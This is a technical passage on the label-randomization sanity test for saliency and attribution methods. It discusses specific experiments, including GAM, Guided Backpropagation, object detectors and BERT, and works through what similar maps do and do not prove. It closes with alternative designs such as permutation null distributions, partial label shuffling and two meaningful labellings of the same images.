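Barkan and colleagues published a similarly small test of their own method, Gradient Activation Maps (GAM). Like GradCAM, GAM combines a layer's feature maps with their gradients. GradCAM first averages the gradient over all positions in a feature map, whereas GAM multiplies the feature map by its gradient position by position and keeps only the positions where both are positive. It then sums the results across each layer's feature maps and averages the resulting maps from the last few layers.

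The researchers tested GAM, a saliency method, on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, which they trained once on true MNIST labels and once on random ones. They showed both maps for one image of the digit 1 and judged that the map was adequate with the true labels and failed with the random ones, so GAM passed. But the model trained on random labels may have used different parts of the image, in which case its map could look wrong to a person and still be correct. GAM also rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, so the published maps don't show whether the two networks' scores differed in size.

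### Guided Backpropagation in 2018 and 2024

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye judged Guided Backpropagation more favourably than the 2018 paper did. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and estimated the uncertainty of its explanations using Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps dropout on after training. The dropout probability was 0.5, and each run produced a slightly different map. They computed the mean of the maps and their standard deviation at each pixel, then used SSIM to compare the results for true and randomized labels.

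| Method | SSIM of the mean maps | SSIM of the standard-deviation maps |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.894 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.252 | 0.510 |

They compared these values with the maximum of 1 and concluded that both methods pass. They set no threshold in advance, and a standard-deviation SSIM of 0.894 is only slightly below 1, which is a small difference to count as a pass.

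In their version of the test, they expected the explanations to be more uncertain after training on random labels, so the standard deviations should rise. SSIM also can't distinguish a rise from a fall, because its value is the same whichever of the two maps comes first. To judge the direction of the change, they relied on example maps from a single image, which looked noisier after training on random labels.

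The 2018 and 2024 verdicts on Guided Backpropagation need not contradict each other. Both groups saw its maps change, but they used different standards, so the same pair of maps could fail one group's test and pass the other's. Adebayo and colleagues were concerned that the new maps still looked like plausible explanations, and their overall verdict also relied on the parameter test, where the maps hardly changed. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye counted a clear drop in SSIM as enough to pass.

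The measurements also differ. Unlike rank correlation, SSIM depends on the size of the scores, so an SSIM of 0.252 is compatible with a much higher rank correlation. The images are different, since CIFAR-10 photographs lack the black background that makes up most of an MNIST image. The 2024 values are for averages over many dropout runs, while the 2018 maps were made without this averaging.

Without a reference similarity, it is unclear from the 2024 result whether shuffling the labels changed the maps more than a new seed would have, or whether Guided Backpropagation is more sensitive to the labels than Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation's lower SSIM could mean only that its maps vary more between training runs, and multiplication by the same image may keep the Integrated Gradients maps more alike.

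Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye also tested Guided Backpropagation and LIME, each combined with four ways of estimating uncertainty, on California Housing, a dataset for predicting house prices from a few features of each district. A combination passed if its explanations were more uncertain after training on permuted prices. Four of the eight combinations passed: LIME with dropout, LIME with Flipout (which draws the network's weights from a learned probability distribution), and both attribution methods with an ensemble of separately trained networks. Guided Backpropagation with dropout failed, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that dropout and ensembles always pass.

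The network was probably too small for the test to work as intended. With eight input features, three layers of eight units and one output unit, it had only 225 weights, including the bias terms. It couldn't memorize unrelated prices for the roughly 20,000 districts in the dataset, so it would mostly learn to predict something close to the average price everywhere. The experiment then compares a network that has learned the relationship between features and prices with one that has learned very little, instead of one that has memorized its labels.

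### Object detectors

An object detector outputs a box around each object it finds and the object's class. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* used detectors trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, for the parameter test. Retraining on COCO would have taken too long, so the paper's label test used a smaller dataset of sonar images of objects such as chains and drink cartons. The detector, SSD-VGG16, was trained once on the correct annotations and once on annotations with random class labels and random noise added to the box coordinates.

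Training on the random annotations continued until the detector reached a mean average precision of 80% on its training set. This metric combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right, and counts a box as correct if it overlaps the annotated box enough. A score of 80% isn't directly comparable to the usual threshold of 95% accuracy, but it means the detector had fitted much of the random data.

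The researchers then compared maps from Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and their SmoothGrad versions by eye. The maps from the detector trained on random annotations looked smoother and less sharp. For a chain, the smoothed Integrated Gradients maps highlighted substantially different features. For some other objects, the maps differed only in texture and in the size of the scores. The researchers concluded that none of the four methods fails the test, but suggested running it separately for each class.

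These results are hard to interpret because the randomized annotations still contain useful information. A box around a chain still marks an object even if its label is "bottle", and noise in the coordinates may leave the box roughly where it was. Unless the noise was very large, the detector could still learn to distinguish objects from the background. A map that highlights the chain could then correctly explain what the detector learned.

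In the published examples for smoothed Integrated Gradients, the highest scores for the two detectors differ by a factor of more than ten trillion. One possible cause is that the maps explain a class probability that is almost exactly 0 or 1, where the gradient is close to zero. The paper scales each map to the range 0 to 1 for display, which can make even negligible scores look like a meaningful pattern.

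According to the paper's conclusion, another detector, EfficientDet-D0, also passed both tests. The paper's experiments support this only for the parameter test, since the label test used SSD-VGG16.

### Text models and vision transformers

*Investigating Sanity Checks* fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, once with the original labels and once with shuffled ones. The Integrated Gradients explanations from the two models looked very different. Unlike on MNIST, the factor $x - \bar{x}$ did not seem to leave a visible trace of the input. BERT represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers added up the scores for all the numbers in the list to get one score per word. They suggest that the factor's positive and negative contributions largely cancel in this sum.

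The researchers also measured infidelity, the error in using an explanation to predict how a model's output responds to small changes in the input. It hardly differed between models trained on the original labels and those trained on shuffled labels. This fits the idea that an explanation can describe a shuffled-label model about as accurately as an original-label one, even though the explanations differ.

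The experiment has the weaknesses of any test on a fine-tuned model. Both versions of BERT started with the same pretrained weights, and the paper does not report whether the model had memorized the shuffled labels. Kamp and colleagues later compared models trained on random labels with one another, but not with a model trained on the true labels, so their experiments are not runs of this test.

Some recent work on vision transformers uses the parameter test instead, which needs no retraining. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* describes the 2018 paper's sanity check as randomizing a network's layers one after another, and runs that check on its own transformer-like network. After randomization, the correlations with the original maps fell below 0.5. *Playing the network backward*, whose case study includes the vision transformer ViT-B/16, also randomizes weights layer by layer. It compares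 both the finished maps and the paths along which an attribution method sends scores back through the network, and finds that the paths can be used to distinguish a trained network from a randomized one even when the maps look similar.

Training time is a plausible reason for this choice. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* trained its networks on ImageNet for 600 epochs. A label test would need at least one more run of this kind, and a second if both models had to be trained without the data augmentation and weight decay used in the original.

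## What similar maps prove and what they leave open

In the published runs, researchers judged similar maps by different standards, partly because few of them explained what similar maps would prove. The reasoning is simplest when the maps are identical.

### The argument for identical maps

Let $f$ be the model trained on the true labels, $g$ the model trained on permuted labels, and $E(f,x)$ the map that an attribution method $E$ computes for $f$ on input $x$.

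1. The training data of $f$ contained an input-label relationship. Shuffling removed it from the training data of $g$, so $f$ could learn the relationship and $g$ could not.
2. For every input $x$, $E(f,x) = E(g,x)$.
3. Whatever a person or a program infers from an input and its map is therefore the same for both models.
4. So nobody can establish from the maps alone that a model has learned the relationship, or what the relationship is.

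Step 3 holds no matter how someone interprets the maps. Suppose a doctor looks at a map from $f$ and concludes that the network has learned to recognize tumours by a certain shadow. A map from $g$ would have led her to the same conclusion about $g$, which would have been false.

The same point can be made with a guessing game. A coin toss selects one of the two models, and a reader who sees the input and its map has to name the model. The best possible rate of correct answers is

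$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{d}{2}$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance between the maps the two models can produce for that input. It is 0 if both models produce the same maps equally often and 1 if no map could come from both. With identical maps, $d = 0$ and the reader is right half the time, just as she would be without a map.

Adebayo and colleagues write that every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave its output the same. They consider an invariance a reason to reject the method only if the task requires sensitivity to that change. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, similarly argues that a sanity check can't evaluate a method for every task, because the method, the model and the task interact. The conclusion here is limited to one dataset and one architecture, because the premises above cover only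 those.

### Maps that are only similar

Maps from two separately trained networks are rarely identical. If they differ at all, step 3 no longer follows, because the difference might contain the information that the reader needs. If a method always returns the same map for the same model and input, a program with access to both models could win the guessing game every time, even if the two maps differed only after the fifth decimal place. High similarity therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that someone who can't see the remaining differences learns nothing from them.

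The remaining differences can be important even when the similarity is very high. Suppose a lesion covers a share $\varepsilon$ of the pixels in a scan. One map ranks the lesion's pixels above all others, the other map ranks them below all others, and the maps are otherwise in the same order. Moving the lesion from the top to the bottom changes the rank of each of its pixels by $1-\varepsilon$ (on a scale from 0 to 1) and that of every other pixel by $\varepsilon$. The rank correlation is then

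$$\rho = 1 - 6\left[\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2 + (1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon^2\right] = 1 - 6\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

A lesion of 20 by 20 pixels covers only 0.8% of a scan of 224 by 224 pixels, so two maps can show opposite results for the lesion and still have a correlation of 0.95. That correlation would normally count as a clear failure of the test. Comparing only the most salient few percent of pixels would reveal the difference.

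A similarity score also measures only part of the map. If the absolute rank correlation is 1 and the signed correlation is 0, the order of importance contains no information about the labels, but the signs may. The signs might help a user who sees positive and negative scores in different colours, but not one who sees only absolute values. The conclusion therefore applies to the method together with the way its maps are displayed.

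Testing only a sample of inputs can also miss rare differences. If none of 300 randomly chosen held-out images shows a difference, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such images would. That is enough to support a claim about typical images, but may not be enough for rare ones. For example, if one scan in 200 has a hospital's tag in the corner, a random sample of 300 scans has a 22% chance of including no tagged scans.

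### Correct maps that do not change

A more serious objection is that both maps may be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) make it most clearly in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network and one with random weights may well both respond to it. If a method highlights the digit for both networks, both maps could be correct, so their similarity is not evidence against the method. They suspect that ImageNet has a milder form of the problem, since many of its photographs show a single object in the centre. They call the task a confounder because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the maps are compared on.

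Yona and Greenfeld's objection to the parameter randomization test applies at least as well to the label test, because a network trained on permuted labels can share many features with an ordinary network.

A small example shows that the objection can be entirely right. Four patients have lumps with diameters of 1, 2, 3 and 4 cm, and the two larger lumps are malignant. A second measurement is 0 for every patient. The true-label model's score for "malignant" increases with the diameter. After a shuffle, the 1 and 3 cm lumps are labeled "malignant", so the permuted-label model's score falls, rises and falls again as the diameter increases. Suppose neither model uses the second measurement, and a method calculates each measurement's share of the total influence on the score. For every patient and both models, it assigns 100% to the diameter and 0% to the other measurement.

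All of these maps are correct, but a doctor can't find out from them that larger lumps are more likely to be malignant in the original data, or that the other model has learned no such rule. The maps record which measurement a model uses and leave out how it uses it. (The signed gradient would do better here. It is positive at every diameter for the true-label model, and for the permuted-label model its sign alternates.)

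Shared features can therefore explain why the maps are similar, but they do not make the maps any more useful for telling which model learned the task. The example also shows that a failure could support two verdicts that need separate evidence:

- The method is unfaithful to the model: its map misrepresents what the model responds to.
- The method is uninformative about the labels: its map is the same whether or not the model has learned the input-label relationship.

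Identical maps show only that the method is uninformative about the labels. An edge detector is also unfaithful to the model, but the method in the lump example is faithful to both models. Some descriptions of the test don't distinguish between being uninformative about the labels and being unfaithful to the model. Adebayo and colleagues avoid this mistake in their CT example, but *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, which uses a mammogram version, concludes that an unchanged map fails to explain the real reason for the model's diagnosis. This doesn't follow, because both models may have had the same reason for their outputs, such as the outline of a mass.

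For some users, a map is inadequate if it is uninformative about the labels. Chaszczewicz cites a survey of clinicians who saw explanations as a way to justify their clinical decisions. A map can't justify a diagnosis if it would have looked the same had the model been trained on random diagnoses.

But a faithful map can be informative when combined with other facts. Suppose the doctor knows that the method is faithful and, from a separate test, that the true-label model is accurate on new patients. She can then infer that diameter helps to predict malignancy, because the model predicts well and uses nothing else. The label test provides neither fact. An edge detector would have produced the same test result, but the inference from its map would have been unfounded.

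After a failure, researchers can check whether the maps are faithful by hiding the highlighted region and measuring how much the class score changes in each model. If both scores change far more than they do when a random region of the same size is hidden, the similar maps are probably right about both models. Class scores are a better measure than accuracy here, because the permuted-label model's accuracy on held-out inputs is already at chance. However, hiding pixels can add misleading information. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces an example in which a ResNet-50 misclassified a photograph of a flatworm no matter which regions were removed. One wrong answer was "crossword puzzle", apparently because of the pattern of missing squares.

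### Passing for the wrong reasons

A bad saliency method can pass the test. Fresh random noise passes, for example, although a comparison with reference similarity reveals the problem. That comparison does not catch every bad method, however. A procedure could measure the network's accuracy on held-out inputs, then return the output of an edge detector if the accuracy is well above chance and a blank map otherwise. Two accurate true-label models would then get identical maps, while the permuted-label model would get a blank one. No legitimate method could pass by a wider margin, but the edges show nothing about what the network learned.

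| Procedure | Do new labels change the map? | Does a new seed change the map? | What the map reveals about the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | No | No | Nothing |
| Shares of influence in the lump example | No | No | Which measurement it uses |
| Fresh noise | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Edge detector that goes blank for inaccurate networks | Yes | No | Whether it is accurate |

Real methods can have a milder version of the last problem. Gupta and Arora expected their competition between classes to leave the map almost blank when gradients are random. If a map does go blank for a badly trained network, that suggests the method responds to the network, but it doesn't show that the method's map for a good network is correct. The same caution applies when a paper uses a passed test to support its new method, as *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* does using rank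 correlations for a VGG-19.

Passing the label test is thus not sufficient. It is necessary for learning about the input-label relationship from the maps alone, but not for explaining a model correctly. The method in the lump example fails the test, yet correctly explains which measurement each model uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore makes too strong a claim about the label test when it describes both randomization tests as necessary for a method "to be called an explanation".

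Researchers can also easily satisfy the checklist in the same paper without running the label test, because they need to report at least one of the two randomization tests, not both. Both worked examples report only the parameter test. The paper's table of published evidence marks Integrated Gradients and gradient times input as passing the label test, citing the 2018 paper. Adebayo and colleagues had listed neither method as a clear pass, because the maps looked alike even where the rankings differed. The table does not mention that the outline of the digit was still visible after label randomization.

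Yona and Greenfeld found that the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed the parameter randomization test on tasks they designed to avoid confounding. They therefore suspect that the necessary condition is too weak to help anyone choose between existing methods.

### Should a memorizing network's map look meaningless?

Sources differ on what the permuted-label model's map should look like. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* requires only that the attribution change. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* expects significant differences if the method depends on the labels. *Unifying VXAI* expects low similarity because only the true-label model's maps reflect meaningful features, and explanations should highlight meaningful structures, "not artifacts of memorization". *Trustworthy Machine Learning* goes further and expects a model trained on random labels to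 produce uninformative explanations, as do Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye.

A map that correctly explains memorization can meet one of these expectations but not the other. Suppose the permuted-label model has memorized the label "truck" for a training photograph of a bird, which it recognizes by a branch in the corner. A correct map for "truck" highlights the branch, while the true-label model's map highlights the bird. The similarity between the maps is therefore low, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and *Unifying VXAI* require. But the map for "truck" is still informative about the permuted-label model. If such maps had to be meaningless, this correct map would fail the test and a map of random noise would pass.

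The rule against artifacts of memorization has the same problem. *Unifying VXAI* classifies the test as a measure of fidelity, meaning agreement with the model. By that standard, a map of a model that has memorized its labels should highlight whatever the model used to memorize them. The claim that the map should contain no information is defensible only if "information" means what the model has learned about the relationship between inputs and labels, since it has learned nothing about that relationship.

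If a network trained on permuted labels recognizes its training images by their outlines, a correct map of it will look sensible. A figure in *Unifying VXAI* suggests why people expect a meaningless map instead. Either the method or the model could be at fault when a map looks odd, while both could be right or both wrong when it looks plausible. In the label test, the experimenter already knows that the model has learned nothing useful about the labels, so people may conclude that a good method should give it an odd map and that a plausible map exposes a bad method. This reasoning assumes that a network that memorizes must rely on odd parts of the image.

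*Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) ran into a similar problem with the parameter test. Its method, audioLIME, explains a music classifier's prediction by giving each component of a recording a weight. These weights "may or may not look reasonable" whether or not the classifier has been trained, so a single explanation reveals little. The researchers therefore generated explanations from ten untrained networks and checked which components ranked as most important, expecting them to differ from those of a trained network. The label test should also rely on comparing models, because a single map can look reasonable or unreasonable whichever labels the model was trained on.

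### Finding spurious cues

Developers often use saliency maps to look for spurious cues, which are features that predict the label in the training data for the wrong reason. In the standard example, a network tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

Suppose a true-label model has learned to use snow in the background as a cue for classifying animals, and its maps are identical to those of a permuted-label model on the same photographs. If the maps highlight the snow, so do those of the permuted-label model, which has not learned the cue. If they highlight the animal, they don't show the cue. Either way, the maps are not evidence that the network has learned it. A developer could still take highlighted snow as a reason to suspect that the model relies on it, and check by editing the background.

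A failure on data without such a cue is less conclusive. On MNIST, the digit may be the only thing to highlight, so a method that fails there might still highlight a tag in the corner if a network relied on one. The more direct check is to plant a cue, confirm that the network uses it, and see whether the method highlights it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes such a protocol for text, with inserted words as the cues.

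There is also evidence from people who used the maps. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* discusses a user study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, in which participants saw $K$ examples with a network's predictions and explanations, then tried to predict its output on new images. The study's measure of usefulness was

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after training without explanations}}$$

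A control group saw maps computed from the image alone, in case seeing any picture made people try harder. For wolves and huskies, every attribution method did better than the control, so the methods' maps must have contained information about the network that the image alone did not. GradCAM, SmoothGrad and occlusion (which covers parts of the image in turn) were among the most useful. A method that fails the label test on such photographs can't help people decide whether the network has learned the snow rule any more than the control does.

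### Debugging labels

Someone who suspects that a dataset contains wrong labels might inspect the maps of its training images, hoping that mislabelled images have different maps. This works only if the maps depend on whether the network learned an image's label from a general pattern or memorized it. A method that produces the same maps of training images for the true-label and permuted-label models is therefore unsuitable for this use. Adebayo and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about finding outliers in the data. Getting the same maps on held-out inputs alone is weaker evidence against the method, because the suspect labels belong to training images.

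Passing the test is also weak evidence that a method can reveal wrong labels in a real dataset. The test compares a network trained on correct labels with one trained on labels that are almost all arbitrary, while a real dataset may have a few wrong labels among thousands of correct ones. A method could easily produce different maps for the two networks and still give no sign of a single wrong label. The variant in *Unifying VXAI* that randomizes only some of the labels is closer to the real problem.

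Saliency maps may also be the wrong tool for explaining a bizarre prediction. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that the cause can be defective training examples rather than any particular feature of the input. In that case, a method that attributes the prediction to individual training examples addresses the cause more directly.

### Scientific discovery from a trained model

Failing the label test is most damaging when a researcher trains an accurate network on a problem that people do not know how to solve, then studies its maps to learn what predicts the answer. A developer who knows what a wolf looks like can recognize an absurd map, but this researcher has no such knowledge to compare against. If the maps do not change after the shuffle, the method would have produced the same "discovery" from shuffled labels, where there is nothing to discover. The maps therefore cannot be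 the only evidence for a discovery, but they could still support one if the network is accurate and other tests have established that the method is faithful, as in the lump example.

People can learn from saliency maps. In another part of the user study, participants who could not tell certain types of leaf apart studied a network's maps and then classified new leaves. SmoothGrad helped most consistently. The researchers scored the participants against the true leaf types, which is possible only when those types are known. On a third task, predicting when an ImageNet classifier would be wrong, no method improved on the baseline.

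The study also compared usefulness with standard scores for faithfulness. The correlation varied from task to task and was negative for the wolves and the leaves. The scores came from tests other than label randomization, but the result is still a reason not to expect a method to help people just because it passes a technical check.

Even a correct map of an accurate network describes the network directly and the world only indirectly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that published applied papers have used attributions to claim that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. No standard method supports such claims without strong extra assumptions. For example, a network could predict a disease very well from a mark that doctors draw on a scan after diagnosing it. A map that highlights the mark would correctly show what the network relies on, but it wouldn't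 help anyone understand the disease.

### Describing an architecture before training

A map that fails the test might still show what an architecture responds to before it has learned anything, as Adebayo and colleagues point out. Networks with random weights already process images in non-trivial ways, and a randomly initialized network trained on a single damaged image can remove noise or fill in missing parts without any other data. Adebayo and colleagues recommend using maps that do not depend on the training data only for tasks where knowledge of the architecture is enough.

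The label test can't establish that a method is suitable for studying a network's architecture, because an edge detector also fails the test and its output doesn't depend on the architecture. To check whether a method is suitable, a researcher could compute maps for the same images from untrained networks with different architectures, using several random seeds for each. If the maps differ more between architectures than between seeds, the method is responding to the architecture.

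## Designs that answer more than a single shuffle

A single shuffle can show that a method's maps do not depend on the input-label relationship, but it can't show which scores in a map are higher than chance would produce, how the maps change as the relationship weakens, or whether any of the maps are correct. Researchers have used four other designs to answer these questions: retraining on many shuffles, shuffling only some of the labels, giving the same images a second meaningful set of labels, and planting a cue that the network has to use.

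### Many permutations

Retraining on many shuffles gives each feature its own range of chance scores. The researcher first trains a model on the true labels and records each feature's score. They then shuffle the labels, retrain in the same way and record the scores again, perhaps 100 or 1,000 times. Each feature's scores from the shuffled-label models form a null distribution, which shows what scores to expect if the labels had nothing to do with the inputs.

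This idea is older than the label test. Altmann and colleagues proposed it for random forests, which combine many decision trees, in *Permutation importance* (2010). Random forests tend to give too much importance to categorical variables with many categories. Such a variable also scores high when the labels are random, so comparing its score with its own null distribution corrects for the bias. (The name is confusing, because "permutation importance" more often means shuffling the values of one feature and leaving the labels alone.)

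Permuting the labels does not change the correlations between features, as *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* points out. The simplest rule in that comparison keeps a feature only if it scores higher with the true labels than in every permuted run. Altmann and colleagues needed fewer permutations because they fitted a normal, lognormal or gamma distribution to the null scores. In 2025, *Exploratory integration of near-infrared spectroscopy with clinical data* applied a modified version of their method to select features for detecting hepatitis C in blood serum.

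Brain-imaging researchers use the same design on maps. A linear support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a weighted sum of features. When trained on brain scans, it learns one weight for each voxel, a small cube of the scan, and the weights form a map of the brain. In *Support vector machine classification of arterial volume‐weighted arterial spin tagging images*, the null hypothesis is that the two brain states do not differ, which would make the scans' labels interchangeable. *Support vector machine-based classification of schizophrenia patients and healthy controls* used 5,000 permutations to calculate a p-value for every voxel's weight.

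For *Decoding the perception of pain from fMRI using multivariate pattern analysis*, counting permutations was too slow, because the p-values had to be small enough to survive a correction for the number of voxels in the whole brain. The researchers ran 2,000 permutations, treated each voxel's null distribution as normal and calculated

$$t_v = \frac{w_v - \hat\mu_v}{\hat\sigma_v}$$

where $w_v$ is the voxel's true-label weight, and $\hat\mu_v$ and $\hat\sigma_v$ are the mean and standard deviation of its permuted-label weights. A test of normality at the 5% level rejected fewer than 0.01% of the voxels' distributions. That is less reassuring than it sounds, since a well-calibrated test would reject about 5% of distributions that really are normal. The test they used, Kolmogorov–Smirnov, becomes far too lenient if the mean and variance come from the same data, which may be what happened here.

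### The null distribution of a linear model

The gradient map of a linear model is its weight vector. If the weights are fitted by least squares, their mean and covariance over all permutations of the labels have exact formulas. Let the rows of $X$ be the $n$ inputs and its columns the features, with each column centred to sum to 0. The weights are $\hat w = Ay$, where $A = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$ and $y$ is the vector of numeric labels, with mean $\bar y$ and sample variance $s^2$.

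1. After a random permutation, every label is equally likely to be in every position, so each entry of $y$ has mean $\bar y$ and variance $s^2(n-1)/n$.
2. The labels always add up to the same total, so a high label in one position makes the others slightly lower. Any two entries have covariance $-s^2/n$. The full covariance matrix is therefore $s^2(I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top/n)$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.
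3. Because the columns of $X$ add up to 0, $A\mathbf{1} = 0$. The mean of the weights is $\bar y A\mathbf{1} = 0$, and the part of the covariance that contains $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ disappears:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat w] = 0, \qquad \text{Cov}(\hat w) = s^2 AA^\top = s^2 (X^\top X)^{-1}$$

With 101 people, two features and all variances equal to 1, each weight has a null standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$ if the features are uncorrelated and $1/\sqrt{100(1-0.9^2)} = 0.23$ if their correlation is 0.9. A weight of 0.2 is two standard deviations from zero in the first case and less than one in the second, but a map of the raw weights would show it the same way in both.

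The formula resembles the ordinary standard error of a regression, but it uses the variance of the labels instead of the variance of the residuals. If the features explain 75% of the variance in the labels, the permutation null is about twice as wide as the ordinary standard error implies. The two differ because shuffling tests a different hypothesis. According to *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, permuting the response corresponds to the global null hypothesis that the response is independent of all the features at once.

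A single feature can have a low p-value even if it is unrelated to the label by itself. Suppose one voxel records a sign of disease plus scanner noise, and another records only the noise. The best linear model subtracts the second voxel from the first, which gives the second a large negative weight, far outside its null distribution. This weight correctly shows that the model uses the second voxel, but a doctor could easily misread it as showing that the voxel itself is related to the disease.

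When there are more voxels than people, $X^\top X$ has no inverse, but the weights of an SVM are still approximately a linear function of the labels, $w = By$. *Sign-Consistency Based Variable Importance for Machine Learning in Brain Imaging* uses this approximation, from earlier work by Gaonkar and Davatzikos, to avoid retraining. If the labels are 1 and −1 and a share $p_1$ of the people are patients, each random label has variance $4p_1(1-p_1)$. If the labels are also treated as independent draws, weight $j$ has a null variance of $4p_1(1-p_1)\sum_i B_{ji}^2$. This shortcut is not available for a deep network, because its weights are not a linear function of its training labels.

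### How many permutations are enough?

If $b$ of $B$ permutations give a score at least as high as the true labels do, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

The added 1 counts the true labelling, which is also one of the possible arrangements. If the labels are unrelated to the inputs, the true-label score is equally likely to have any rank among the $B+1$ scores, so it comes first with probability $1/(B+1)$. With 100 permutations, the p-value can't be lower than $1/101 \approx 0.0099$.

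Zare (2026) ran into this limit in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*. The benchmark tests whether large pretrained networks, such as REVE and BIOT, extract useful features from EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Zare permuted labels to test predictive performance, not saliency maps, but the same arithmetic applies. Zare measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

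| Task and network | True labels | 100 permutations, mean ± SD | Distance in SDs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures, REVE | 0.793 | 0.502 ± 0.010 | 29 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy, REVE | 0.860 | 0.507 ± 0.114 | 3.1 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia, BIOT | 0.687 | 0.498 ± 0.090 | 2.1 | 0.0198 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia, REVE | 0.670 | 0.517 ± 0.106 | 1.4 | 0.0990 |

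The top two rows have the same p-value because no permutation reached the true-label result in either, even though one result is 29 standard deviations from the null mean and the other is about 3. Reporting this distance along with the p-value shows the difference.

The limit is a bigger problem for maps because they have so many scores. Testing each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 map at the 5% level would flag about 2,500 by chance. Dividing the 5% by the number of pixels would prevent this, but reaching such a low p-value would take about a million permutations. Recording only the highest score in each permuted-label map requires far fewer. With 100 permutations, a pixel in the true-label map is then significant at the 5% level if no more than four of the 100 maxima equal or exceed its score.

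The permutations also have to preserve the structure of the data. Zare shuffled the seizure labels within each patient, because every patient had segments with and without seizures. For the dementia tasks, all of a participant's segments received the same shuffled diagnosis. Shuffling the labels segment by segment would have given the same participant contradictory diagnoses, which never happens in the real data.

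These designs don't require training to memorization. The null distribution should show what the normal training procedure produces when there is no relationship to find, and a linear model with two features couldn't memorize 101 arbitrary labels. The procedure does need to be the same for true and permuted labels. In one of Zare's other comparisons, REVE was fine-tuned on one group of recordings for up to 20 epochs with correct labels, but only up to 10 with scrambled labels. The average AUROC on another group was 0.8397 with correct labels and 0.8392 with scrambled ones. Because the training limits differed, this near-tie does not prove that the labels made no difference.

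For a deep network, a null distribution for a single image's map has a useful side effect. With gradient times input, a pixel's brightness is a factor in both its score and its null standard deviation, so dividing one by the other cancels it. The outline of a digit can then no longer appear in the map just because it is in the image. (Black pixels have no $t$-score, because their null standard deviation is 0.)

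Repeating the shuffle takes more training time. Zare kept the pretrained networks frozen and retrained only a simple classifier on top of them for each permutation, but testing a whole network's maps means training the whole network each time. At the speed of Attri and Guth's small convolutional networks, 100 permutations would take under eight hours on one graphics processor. Few people would have the computing resources to do the same for an ImageNet classifier.

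### Shuffling some of the labels

Shuffling a growing share of the labels shows how much of the input-label relationship must be lost before the maps change. The researcher might permute 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100% of the labels, train networks on each version, and plot how similar their maps are to those of a true-label model. The 0% point gives the reference similarity, and the 100% point is the ordinary label test.

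The curve is easier to interpret with held-out accuracy on the horizontal axis than with the share of permuted labels. Suppose there are ten balanced classes and 90% of the labels have been permuted. About 19% of bird photographs still have the label "bird", compared with 9% for each wrong class, so a network can still learn that "bird" is the best guess. Maps that have barely changed at this point may be correct.

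Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, also used partial shuffling, with networks that take graphs as input, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. One task was to predict whether a molecule contains a benzene ring. The researchers knew which atoms a correct map should highlight, so they could score every map for accuracy. They shuffled the labels within subsets ranging from 0% to 100% of the training set and checked whether the maps became less accurate as the networks did.

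They measured this with Kendall's rank correlation. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs of trained networks in which the better network has more accurate maps, minus the share in which it has less accurate ones. Class activation mapping (CAM), a predecessor of GradCAM that multiplies the last layer's features by the output weights, had the highest correlations overall. On the benzene task with one of the architectures, the correlation was strong for CAM but not for gradient times input.

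Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues call a method faithful if its correlation is high, but this assumes that a less accurate network relies on the wrong atoms. A network trained on half-shuffled labels might still rely on the benzene ring and make mistakes for another reason. A faithful map would still highlight the ring, so the method would get a low score even though its map was correct. Training length could also distort the result, because the maps became less accurate in later epochs even when the networks were not overfitting. If noisier labels take longer to fit, the maps could get worse from the longer training alone.

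A curve of map similarity is also ambiguous, because permuting more labels both weakens the relationship between images and labels and gives the network more to memorize. To separate these effects, a researcher can train a network without the permuted images. If its maps still resemble the true-label model's but the partly shuffled network's maps do not, memorization is the likely cause of the difference. The design takes 18 networks, three at each of six levels of shuffling, plus any of these controls.

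### Two meaningful labellings of the same images

The correct maps for a network that memorized random labels are hard to specify, and they may resemble the true-label model's maps because the two networks share features. Training the second network on another real task with the same images reduces both problems. If the two tasks depend on different objects, correct maps should differ.

Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to images of handwritten digits. They trained one network to recognize the digit and another to identify which shape, if any, had been added, and both were 99% accurate. In the published examples, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

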